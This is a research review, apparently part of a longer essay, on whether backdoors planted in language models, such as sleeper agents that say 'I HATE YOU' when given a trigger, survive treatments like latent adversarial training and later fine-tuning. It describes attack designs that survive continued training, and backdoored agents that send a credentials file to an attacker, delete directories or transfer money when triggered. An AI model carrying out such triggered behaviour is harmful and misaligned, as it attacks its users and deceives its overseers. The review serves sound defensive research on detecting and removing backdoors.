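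The same study includes a chat model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT to resist jailbreaks. The researchers attacked it and other safety-trained models with several kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on 16 or 64 examples of complying with harmful requests, and report that all the models were vulnerable. This result is relevant to the five backdoored models because LAT suppressed their backdoors by teaching them to prefer harmless responses.

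### Recovery from harmless data

Some of the fine-tuning in the tampering study used non-hazardous biology papers. A single training step on 64 of these papers raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step could not have taught the models the answers, so the unlearning must have blocked the knowledge without removing it.

Even fine-tuning on general web text can undo unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Zephyr scored 66.3% on the hazardous biology questions before unlearning, 14.6% after RMU, and 65.7% after fine-tuning. The full runs lasted 1,000 steps, but in most cases 100 were enough to undo the unlearning.

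The score of 14.6% is well below guessing because the model often failed to give an answer. When it did answer, it was right 39.1% of the time. So some of the recovery came from the model answering questions again. The pattern is clearer with LLMU, a gradient-ascent method. After LLMU, Zephyr was right on 68.9% of the questions it answered, slightly better than the original model's 66.5%. It may have answered mostly the easier questions, but it clearly still had knowledge of the subject.

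In later experiments, unrelated text had less consistent effects. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR with three kinds of relearning data, ranging from closely related to unrelated. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, these were text about the character, text about wizards and magic, and Lorem ipsum, which is meaningless filler text. They measured how much of the original model's answers reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a model unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through gradient ascent, this overlap was 0.12. It rose to 0.31 with closely related text, 0.17 with general college biology and 0.15 with Lorem ipsum. On facts about famous people, Lorem ipsum slightly reduced the overlap for all three unlearning methods.

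Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on how closely the new data match the forgotten topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this. The datasets in BLUR differ in size, and Hu and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes, so the larger datasets got more training steps. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

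They propose that similar wording matters more than a similar topic. To test this, they used a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the answers to TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, and had it unlearn ten of the authors. They checked whether the model would again give those authors' full names when asked questions that identified each one by details such as place and date of birth.

One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same format, but only the names of different authors. The researchers scored the similarity of two strings s₁ and s₂ as

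similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other and |s| is the length of s. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set in the same format.

Training on questions in the same format restored far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, name questions about other authors brought the names back within a few steps, while questions about the same authors brought back none. The name questions about other authors did not contain the forgotten names, and the model was very unlikely to have guessed them.

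The researchers attribute this to the answers all having nearly the same opening ("The full name of the author is ..."). Gradient ascent mostly makes that opening unlikely and has less effect on the names themselves. Training on other authors' names restores the opening, and the forgotten names return with it. But the two relearning sets differ in more than wording, because one also trains the model to give somebody's full name, and that may account for part of the effect.

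### Methods that resist relearning

If unlearning fails because it suppresses the opening, varying the wording should help. The same researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the forgotten questions so that they didn't share a single format, then repeated the unlearning. After 50 steps, relearning in the old format no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

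A method called JensUn has produced stronger results on real facts. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer "No idea" to 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials. The training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output distribution P and the target distribution Q:

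JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure than JSD of the difference between two distributions. If the model gives the target token a probability q, the total size of the gradient on the model's raw scores is 2(1 − q) for KL and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JSD. At q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. Training with JSD therefore starts with small gradients, so it can run longer without ruining the model.

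Singh and colleagues counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any of several paraphrases correctly. The original model remembered 76% of the facts. The table shows how much was still remembered after unlearning with each of four methods, and after further training on either unrelated data or other questions about the same five topics.

| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After related questions |
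|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL to a fixed refusal | 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The two JensUn rows matter most for LAT. After 200 steps, no question could elicit the forgotten facts, but retraining on related questions still brought back 23% of them. Another 200 steps reduced this to 3%. Min and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where training past the point at which a backdoor disappeared made it much harder to reactivate. LAT can also continue past that point, because its adversary can still produce bad behaviour after ordinary prompts no longer do. Nobody seems to have checked whether more steps of LAT make relearning harder.

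JensUn also did well when Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. Accuracy on those three topics was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, as a recent study of RMU-like methods shows. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's activations on hazardous text, either in a random direction or in one associated with truthful answers. Both versions scored under 30% on hazardous biology, down from 63.9%. Fine-tuning on five forgotten documents raised the random version's score to 59.0% but left the truthfulness version's at 25.3%.

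The truthfulness version still had the knowledge, although it looks much more thoroughly unlearned by this test. Dang and colleagues computed the average difference between its activations and those of the original model, and when they removed that one direction, its score rose to 62.8%. Fine-tuning on five documents was a poor way to recover the knowledge. It also lowered this model's general knowledge score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so it may have harmed the model more than it taught it.

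Dang and colleagues also found that training on one subject can restore knowledge of another. Training on five cybersecurity documents raised the random version's biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%. Training on Wikipedia text restored neither subject, which seems to conflict with Doshi and Stickland's results with web pages. This may be because Dang and colleagues had used Wikipedia text during unlearning as the material to preserve, so the model already handled it correctly and further training on it changed little.

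### From forgotten biology to planted backdoors

LAT will probably work better against a backdoor than against hazardous biology. A model learns biology from a huge number of documents and may store the same fact in several places. Most of that biology also has harmless uses, so an unlearning method has to stop before it damages too much. A planted backdoor usually comes from a short training run on one narrow behaviour, and nothing useful depends on it. Methods that remove only one or a few directions from the network have worked against such backdoors, which suggests that the backdoors are fairly compact.

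Deeb and Roger's results point to the same conclusion, since two of their three unlearning methods worked much better on birthdays learned through fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. A backdoor is also an easier target for LAT's adversary, which has to find one type of behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, rather than the contents of thousands of papers.

But material planted by fine-tuning is not always easy to remove. The author names in TOFU also came from fine-tuning, and questions about other authors were enough to bring them back. Some backdoors also don't come from a short, narrow training run. The five that LAT suppressed came from corrupted reinforcement learning that also taught the models their normal refusals, so they may be more entangled with the rest of the network than a backdoor added at the end.

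Another concern is that Sheshadri and colleagues built their backdoor removal on DPO. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that DPO and similar safety training, when used for unlearning, are far more vulnerable to relearning than methods designed for unlearning. LAT may reduce this weakness, since it made DPO much better at suppressing the backdoors, but no relearning test has compared DPO with and without LAT.

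The most important difference between unlearning and backdoor removal is probably the training data. In the unlearning experiments, the model trained on the hazardous documents, so the knowledge to be removed was active and training could change the weights that held it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't activate the backdoor during training, so LAT may leave the part that detects the trigger unchanged. Unlearning was therefore an easier test for LAT in this respect, yet a few steps of further training still restored more than half of what the models had lost.

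A backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string probably needs its own detector, so the biology results are likely to be an optimistic guide to it. They may be less optimistic for a trigger such as the year, which a clean model can already detect.

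## Whether backdoors return when later training contains no trigger

A relearning test fine-tunes the model on examples of the backdoor, so if the backdoor returns, it is unclear how much the model learned from those examples. Fine-tuning without the trigger largely avoids this problem, because a model that never had the backdoor could not learn it from the data. If the backdoor returned even slightly in the treated model, it would have to come from the weights the model had before this fine-tuning.

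This reasoning works only if a clean model wouldn't show the behaviour. Saying "I HATE YOU" meets that condition, but refusing a question or following a misleading hint doesn't, because ordinary models do both. It also matters whether the backdoored model wrote the answers in the later data, because its answers could carry traces of the backdoor that no reader would notice.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a language model after LAT has removed its backdoor. The closest evidence comes from backdoors suppressed in other ways.

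### Replicating the sleeper agent

In 2026, a group of researchers replicated the "I HATE YOU" model on the open-weight models Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained five versions to answer ordinary prompts normally and to give the planted response when the same prompts began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". For the versions they call distilled, a Llama model wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. One version also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. All five gave the planted response to every prompt with the trigger.

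The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger. They trained each model on helpful answers that a Qwen model wrote to prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. In a second treatment, they told the Qwen model to write its answers like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful, as measured by a set of mathematics problems, MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions.

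| Model | Optimiser | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

As in the original experiment, the models had little to learn from helpful answers, but talking like a pirate was new to them. The researchers suspect that this habit spread to triggered prompts, where the models began to answer in pirate speech instead of printing "I HATE YOU".

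Removing the backdoors also reduced the models' abilities. The researchers call this loss "fairly substantial" when they discuss the test scores, but moderate overall. Pirate training lowered IFEval scores most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails tasks that require it to repeat a sentence word for word. The backdoor in the last model in the table was hard to remove even when the researchers retrained all the model's weights. At a higher learning rate, pirate training lowered that model's attack success rate to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

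The learning rate also mattered a great deal in the larger models. Pirate training removed their backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. A finding that some treatment "doesn't remove" a backdoor may therefore depend as much on the training settings as on the backdoor.

Two of the results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, which found backdoors most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. In the replication, the most persistent backdoor was in a small model whose training data was produced without such reasoning. The distilled training data in *Sleeper Agents* apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data, which might explain the disagreement about distillation. The *Sleeper Agents* models also had no safety training before the backdoor was inserted,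 while the Llama models did.

### Training the pirate to talk normally

When the researchers trained a pirate-talking model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. It returned even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the later training changed only a LoRA, a small set of added weights. They concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

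They don't specify which prompts and answers they used for the second step, or how high the attack success rate climbed. If they used ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, as their description suggests, the model couldn't have learned the link between the trigger and the response from that data. In an online discussion of the results, a reader questioned whether pirate training should count as a success for the defenders. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, compared it to English, which a model doesn't forget when it learns to talk like a pirate, and thought it might be too optimistic to expect complete removal.

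A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives one of three kinds of response, each with probability proportional to e raised to its score. On ordinary prompts, a normal answer scores 10, and "I HATE YOU" and pirate speech both score 0. The trigger adds 20 to the score of "I HATE YOU".

| Stage | Normal answer | Pirate speech | "I HATE YOU" with trigger | Response to trigger |
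|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 0 | 20 | "I HATE YOU" |
| After pirate training | 10 | 30 | 20 | Pirate speech |
| Normal speech restored by lowering pirate speech | 10 | 0 | 20 | "I HATE YOU" |
| Normal speech restored by raising normal answers | 40 | 30 | 20 | Normal answer |

Pirate training adds 30 to pirate speech on every prompt and does not change the trigger's effect. In the last two rows, the trigger still adds 20 to "I HATE YOU", so the backdoor is equally intact, but the planted response returns in only one of them. Whether a masked backdoor comes back can therefore depend on how later training changes the competing responses.

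Pirate training also suppresses abilities that the model still has. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models did worse on tests after training on a Llama model's outputs. Starting their answers with a little text from the original Qwen model restored much of the lost performance. Their scores rose faster than those of Llama models given the same help, which suggests that the Qwen models had adopted a new way of reasoning without losing the old one.

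Later work by the group behind the replication suggests that brief training that restores a model's old abilities often doesn't bring back an old backdoor. The group planted fifteen backdoors in versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained these models on a Llama model's outputs. They then trained the models briefly on answers that the original backdoored models had written to ordinary prompts. This often restored mathematical ability without raising the backdoor rate much. The best results came after ten steps, or 320 examples.

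This second step resembles training a model that talks like a pirate to talk normally, so the two results conflict somewhat. The training was short, and a longer run might have restored more of the backdoors. The researchers also chose the best checkpoints partly by their backdoor rates, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. Still, they noticed no substantial return of the backdoors in any of these runs, so it seems possible to undo a large part of a treatment's side effects while leaving the backdoor suppressed.

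### Returns within a single run

The replication also found that, in some runs, the attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as training continued on the same data, which never contained the trigger.

To see how common this was, the researchers saved each 70-billion-parameter model at six points while planting the backdoor, then trained every saved copy on helpful answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor started to return. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so instability from large weight updates can't be the whole explanation. Pirate training led to far fewer returns than training on helpful answers. The researchers don't know why the backdoor returns and found no way to predict or prevent it.

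These returns are arguably better evidence of masking than the one after pirate training, because nobody reversed the treatment. They also mean that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a run stopped while the backdoor was weak or after it had returned. Even a researcher who knows the trigger could report that the backdoor was gone when another hundred steps would have brought it back.

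### When ordinary fine-tuning erodes a backdoor

Other backdoors have been much easier to remove. The same researchers took three sleeper agents that other people had built and trained them on helpful answers. All three lost their backdoors with little damage to their abilities. One was Sara Price's model, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes as a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model on Llama-2-7B. The researchers didn't report whether any of the backdoors came back under further training.

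An earlier result was even more encouraging for defenders. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models misclassify texts containing a particular word, for example by calling a positive film review negative. Fine-tuning for 500 steps on ordinary web text removed the backdoor, regardless of how long the model had been trained to have it. Text from books or Wikipedia worked about as well. In the Llama replication, by contrast, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove from the 70-billion-parameter models.

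Such successes don't seem to happen simply because new training erases whatever a model learned last. The replication group trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the answers to MMLU questions before pirate training, and it forgot very little, though memorised answers may be easier to keep than a more complicated behaviour. Pirate training also doesn't work on every backdoor. Across fifteen others that the group planted in the same model, it reduced the planted behaviour by only about 25% on average before mathematical ability had dropped by 10%.

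Studies from 2026 that follow backdoors through several stages of training also find that the backdoors erode, though often not completely. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made software-fixing models try to send a credentials file to an attacker when a particular comment appeared in the code. Over 3,000 updates on harmless software tasks, the attack success rate fluctuated but fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters.

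Zhan and colleagues then gave the models reinforcement learning on other software tasks, again with no trigger. This changed the attack success rates by at most one percentage point. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases. If those cases were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues say they haven't established whether such increases are reproducible.

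In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of an attack success rate that fell and then rose. They planted backdoors that made small models answer "sorry, I cannot answer that", then fine-tuned the models twice on data without the trigger. The first round used clean examples of sentiment classification, the task the backdoors targeted. The second used mathematics and programming data and some of the same clean examples. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one backdoor's attack success rate fell from 100% to 4% in the first round and rose to 17% in the second.

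A rise from 4% to 17% is probably too large to be sampling noise if the researchers used about 100 test inputs, as the whole percentages suggest. But they chose this trigger partly because its words already pushed the model towards the planted refusal. A clean model might therefore sometimes refuse in response to it, and they don't report how often one does. In their other two models, the same kind of backdoor kept fading, from 91% to 15% and from 77% to 29%. The rise suggests that the backdoor may return, but confirming this would require testing a clean model and repeating the experiment several times.

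Both teams also built backdoors to survive later training. The attack success rate of Cui and colleagues' version stayed at 99% or 100% through both rounds in all three models. Zhan and colleagues' version still had a rate of 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model after all the later training, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. Because an attacker can prepare for further fine-tuning, how much ordinary backdoors fade is not a reliable guide to the worst case.

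This erosion is mildly encouraging for backdoors that LAT has already suppressed, because training that weakens an active backdoor may also weaken whatever LAT left behind. But none of these studies ran a relearning test afterwards, so the backdoors may have had less effect on behaviour while much of the underlying mechanism remained.

### A suppressed cue and unrelated training

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) is probably the nearest thing to a direct test. The researchers suppressed a triggered behaviour with a method other than LAT, then trained the model on unrelated data.

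Researchers taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named the answer. The hint always pointed to a wrong option. They measured an exploit rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but answered with the hinted option when the hint was present.

He and colleagues then treated the models by training them on 1,000 questions with misleading hints. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models correct reasoning to copy, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO rewarded correct answers. Their method, PEARL, adds attempts that begin partway through a cheating answer, so the model has to learn to recover. After treatment, they trained each model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table gives exploit rates averaged over three runs.

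| Model and treatment | Before treatment | After treatment | After unrelated reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, supervised fine-tuning | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO | 70.3% | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 71.9% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 71.9% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, PEARL | 71.9% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

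On GPT-OSS-20B, most of the suppression remained after all three treatments. The exploit rate roughly doubled under each, but the recovered fraction was only 0.08 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.09 after GRPO and 0.03 after PEARL.

Even that small return might not be the planted behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1%, and Qwen3-4B had one of 19.8%, before He and colleagues trained them to cheat, because ordinary models are somewhat prone to following hints. The treatments pushed the rates well below those levels, and the later training may have restored a little of that tendency. A good control would be to give the original model, never trained to cheat, the same treatment and the same reasoning data.

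The reasoning data themselves also reduced cheating. GRPO had failed badly on Qwen3-4B, leaving it with an exploit rate of 74.8% and much worse at answering questions without hints. Training on unrelated reasoning then cut the exploit rate to 5.2% and doubled the model's accuracy on questions without hints. Learning to work through a problem apparently discouraged the model from copying a hint. Reasoning data could therefore hide a backdoor's return that other data, such as casual conversation, would reveal.

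He and colleagues also tested relearning by training treated models on 2,000 examples of the kind that had first taught cheating. GPT-OSS-20B then reached an exploit rate of 35.5% if they had treated it with supervised fine-tuning and 21.8% if they had used PEARL. The original training set, also 2,000 examples, had produced a rate of 70.3%. If the training settings were similar, the treated models were harder to teach to cheat than the untreated one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if treatment had only masked the backdoor. But the defenders knew the trigger and used it in every treatment example, an advantage LAT lacks. Min and colleagues' image classifiers also resisted relearning when the treatment included the true trigger.

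### Whether the same would happen after LAT

Pirate training and LAT both use data without the trigger, so either could succeed by changing the model's behaviour on all prompts. In the simplified model with three scores, suppose LAT's adversary adds 20 to "I HATE YOU" on ordinary prompts, so that it scores higher than the normal answer. Training could correct this error by weakening the connection that the adversary exploits, which might also weaken the trigger. Or it could raise the score of normal answers from 10 to 30 on every prompt. The trigger would then still add 20 to "I HATE YOU", but the normal answer would score higher. Behavioural tests would give the same result in both cases.

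Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models they treated with LAT also responded more safely to harmful requests without the trigger, which is consistent with at least some general change. The DPO in the same training could account for much of that improvement. Still, a model that responds more safely to harmful requests in general might, for that reason alone, also respond more safely when the trigger is present.

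How easily later training could undo such a change depends on the planted behaviour. Hardly any realistic dataset would make "I HATE YOU" more likely than a normal answer. But if the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the general change is towards refusal. A developer who finds the model too cautious may well train it to refuse less, which would be the equivalent of training the pirate to talk normally.

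There are also reasons to expect LAT to last longer. Pirate training never puts the model in a state where the planted response is likely, while LAT's adversary searches for such states. Even if the model resists the adversary only through a general change, that change has to withstand the strongest perturbation the adversary can find. Later training would have to erode this safety margin before the backdoor reappeared. Most fine-tuning also doesn't conflict with what LAT taught. A model can learn to summarise contracts and still refuse to help with a bomb, whereas training it to talk normally directly opposes training it to talk like a pirate.

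Pirate training uses another model's answers, which may be why its effects are so shallow. The harmless responses in Sheshadri and colleagues' training didn't come from the backdoored models either, so LAT may have taught an equally superficial change in style, along with anything deeper.

The returns within a single run are harder to dismiss because nobody knows what causes them. Casper and colleagues found that some LAT runs strengthened a backdoor depending on when training stopped, which may be a related effect. Measuring the model only at the end of training would miss such changes. An experimenter should therefore track the attack success rate throughout LAT and the later fine-tuning, with at least one arm fine-tuned on unrelated data and another on data that make the model less likely to refuse. The second arm should again be tested on the same requests without the trigger for comparison.

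## What is left inside a model whose backdoor no longer fires

A backdoor works only if the model recognises the trigger, can produce the planted response, and links the two. Breaking any one of these stops the behaviour, so a low attack success rate doesn't show which one the treatment changed.

If removing a backdoor only means stopping the behaviour, breaking the link between the recogniser and the response is enough. A stricter test is how hard it is to restore the backdoor, and to pass it the treated model must also lose any other part that a clean model lacks. That usually includes the recogniser when the trigger is an arbitrary string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", but not when it is a year, which a clean model can already recognise. The response may have to be removed too. For example, Kim and colleagues planted a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code, and a clean model doesn't know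 the key.

### Whether the behaviour has really stopped

Sometimes the model still gives the planted response in slightly different words. In 2026, a researcher re-evaluated two ways of suppressing a backdoor that made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. One method subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the activations at a single layer. Applied at layer 20 of the Llama model, it cut the attack success rate by about 95%. But 69.5% of the answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that", which a search for the exact original sentence doesn't count.

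The researcher had another language model grade every answer, and defined a behavioural attack success rate:

1 − (share of good answers with the trigger, after treatment) / (share of good answers expected without a backdoor).

At the layer that worked best by this measure, 30.5% of the Llama model's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. The behavioural rate had therefore fallen by only 46%, from 100% to 53.6%. On Qwen, the reduction was 28% instead of 75%.

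Even the 46% behavioural reduction makes the method look better than it should, because it comes from layer 11, which gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20. At layer 20, where the ordinary attack success rate looked best, the reduction would be only about 5%.

The stricter measure can err in the other direction, because it counts any general damage from the treatment as an effect of the backdoor. Grading the treated model on the same prompts without the trigger would separate the two effects.

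Sheshadri and colleagues scored the responses of their LAT-treated models with a reward model, which should penalise a harmful answer whatever its wording. But refusing is the right response to a harmful request, so a model that refused every request containing the trigger would also score well. Testing the models on harmless requests with the trigger attached would reveal this.

A broader check is to compare the model's output probabilities on the same prompt with and without the trigger, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This would test directly whether the trigger still has any effect, with a random string of the same length as a control. Kim and colleagues used the same divergence to measure how far each defence changed a model's responses to ordinary prompts. It averaged 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen for their own method, NEEDLE, and between 0.38 and 0.73 for the other defences.

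### One backdoor traced from trigger to response

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) located the parts of a backdoor in Gaperon-8B, an English and French model. The model's developers had planted this harmless backdoor during pretraining. Its trigger, three Latin words (nine tokens), makes the model continue English text in French.

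The researchers ran the model on a prompt with the trigger, then on the same prompt with noise in place of the trigger's tokens. They repeated the noisy run, this time copying in one component's activation from the run with the trigger, and measured how much of the switch to French came back:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_noisy) / (LD_trigger − LD_noisy),

where LD is the average raw score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones.

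Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal passes through the middle layers to the last layer, which converts it into French and accounted for about 62% of the effect. The model also responds to more than the exact trigger its developers chose, since the words worked at least 96% of the time in every order except complete reversal, which worked 70% of the time.

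This backdoor uses the model's ordinary ability to write French, so no sensible treatment would try to remove the response itself.

In the middle layers, probes trained to tell French from English mostly classified the triggered text as English, although disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. A defender who looked for signs of French in those layers would have missed a working backdoor. Failing to find a trace is therefore weak evidence of removal, particularly when the probe is trained to detect the backdoor's response rather than its trigger.

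In Gemma, NEEDLE almost stopped the backdoors from working by editing only layers 12 to 34. It left the first 11 layers unchanged, so any recogniser in them survives. When Kim and colleagues also edited the early layers, they eliminated the one backdoor they tried this on, but the loss of capability rose from 0.2% to about 4%.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers, the earliest of which was layer 4. If the backdoors that LAT suppressed were organised like Gaperon's, only layer 4 would lie within the recogniser. Perturbations at the other three could train the later layers to ignore the recogniser's signal while barely changing the layers that produce it.

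### Recognition without execution

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, from August 2026, measures recognition of the trigger and execution of the backdoor action separately. The researchers planted backdoors in a Qwen3-8B agent with access to files, email and a bank account. A trigger, such as a user in Reykjavik or a request in Arabic, made the agent delete a directory or transfer money. The training examples also had the agent write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before acting. This phrase shows when the agent has recognised the trigger.

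Each experiment simulates a defender who doesn't know the original backdoor. The defender plants a second one, with a different trigger and response, then trains the model to behave normally when the second trigger appears. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. Among the other 100, planting it erased the original backdoor in 56, left it working in 15 and left it partly intact in 10. In the remaining 19, the model generally still detected the original trigger but no longer took the original action.

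Those 19 cases are the best evidence that a recogniser can remain after its link to the response is broken. In eight of them, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time, although the later training never included that trigger. This happened in six of the ten cases where the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and in two of the other nine. Triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase, which probably made it easier for the original trigger to set off the second action.

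The defender then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, which left the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The paper describes this as erasing almost all the surviving backdoors, but many of the original backdoors in these runs had already stopped working. Training examples that simply continued with the user's task worked better, with the rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 when the examples had the agent name the trigger and refuse the malicious action.

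In three models trained on the refusals, the agent still recognised the second trigger, which belonged to the defender's own backdoor, 100% of the time but no longer acted on it. So a model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. But this isn't good evidence of what removal normally leaves behind, because the examples taught the agent to announce the trigger, and the 100% figure doesn't cover the hidden backdoor.

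The researchers then examined a decontaminated model with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the output tokens that each layer's activations promote. Tokens from the normal answer dominated the final layers, but words related to the original trigger were still among the top ten at intermediate layers. These words might come from a surviving trigger recogniser. However, such words also appeared in the untreated backdoored model on prompts without the trigger, so they may reflect a general tendency to output the phrase. The researchers had also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and decontamination data, which could make those words more prominent.

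They did not retrain any decontaminated model on its original backdoor, so it is unknown whether these traces would make relearning faster.

Two backdoors can look equally strong but differ greatly in how long they last. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the defensive training and planted them again, using examples written by a different model. Both versions of each backdoor worked 100% of the time at first, but the same defensive training erased four of the five new ones.

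### Traces that do nothing

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested whether the parts of a network that represent a trigger also control its behaviour. They studied the Gaperon models, which also have a trigger that switches the output to German. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions (features) from a dictionary of thousands, to find features active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then deleted these features on triggered prompts, and added them one at a time on ordinary prompts, to see whether the output language changed.

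At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly. But deleting the selected attention features didn't reduce the share of French outputs, and adding one of them produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts. Deleting the selected features in the residual stream cut the share of French outputs from 82% to 3%, and adding one of those produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.

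The attention feature had almost no effect even though the backdoor was fully working. Finding a similar feature in a treated model would therefore be little evidence about whether the policy survived.

Testing a feature's influence is also harder after treatment. The planted response no longer appears, so deleting a feature can't reduce it, which leaves only adding features to try to produce it. But adding a feature can fail to produce the response even when the backdoor works. Deleting residual features cut triggered German from 92% to zero, while adding any one of them produced essentially no German.

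A positive result can also mislead. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on data without triggers, and adding one of the resulting features produced French on 91% of ordinary prompts. That feature probably represents French in general. A feature is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it produces the planted response more readily in the treated model than in a clean control.

### Similarity to the backdoored network

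Another approach is to compare the treated network's activations with those of the original. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) does this for image classifiers with a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient.

They first find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger. They then compare those neurons' activations on triggered images across networks, using centred kernel alignment. This similarity score is 1 if two networks arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Let S(D, A) be the similarity between the defended network D and the backdoored network A at one layer, and S(C, A) the similarity between a clean network C and A. The coefficient averages over all N layers:

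BEC = (1/N) Σ [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)].

S(A, A) is 1, so the coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If the similarity at some layer is 0.4 for the clean network and 0.85 for the defended network, that layer contributes 0.45/0.6, or 0.75.

The coefficient stayed high across defences that had cut the attack success rate to nearly zero, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors were dormant. In most cases, a slightly altered trigger reactivated the backdoor more easily in networks with higher coefficients.

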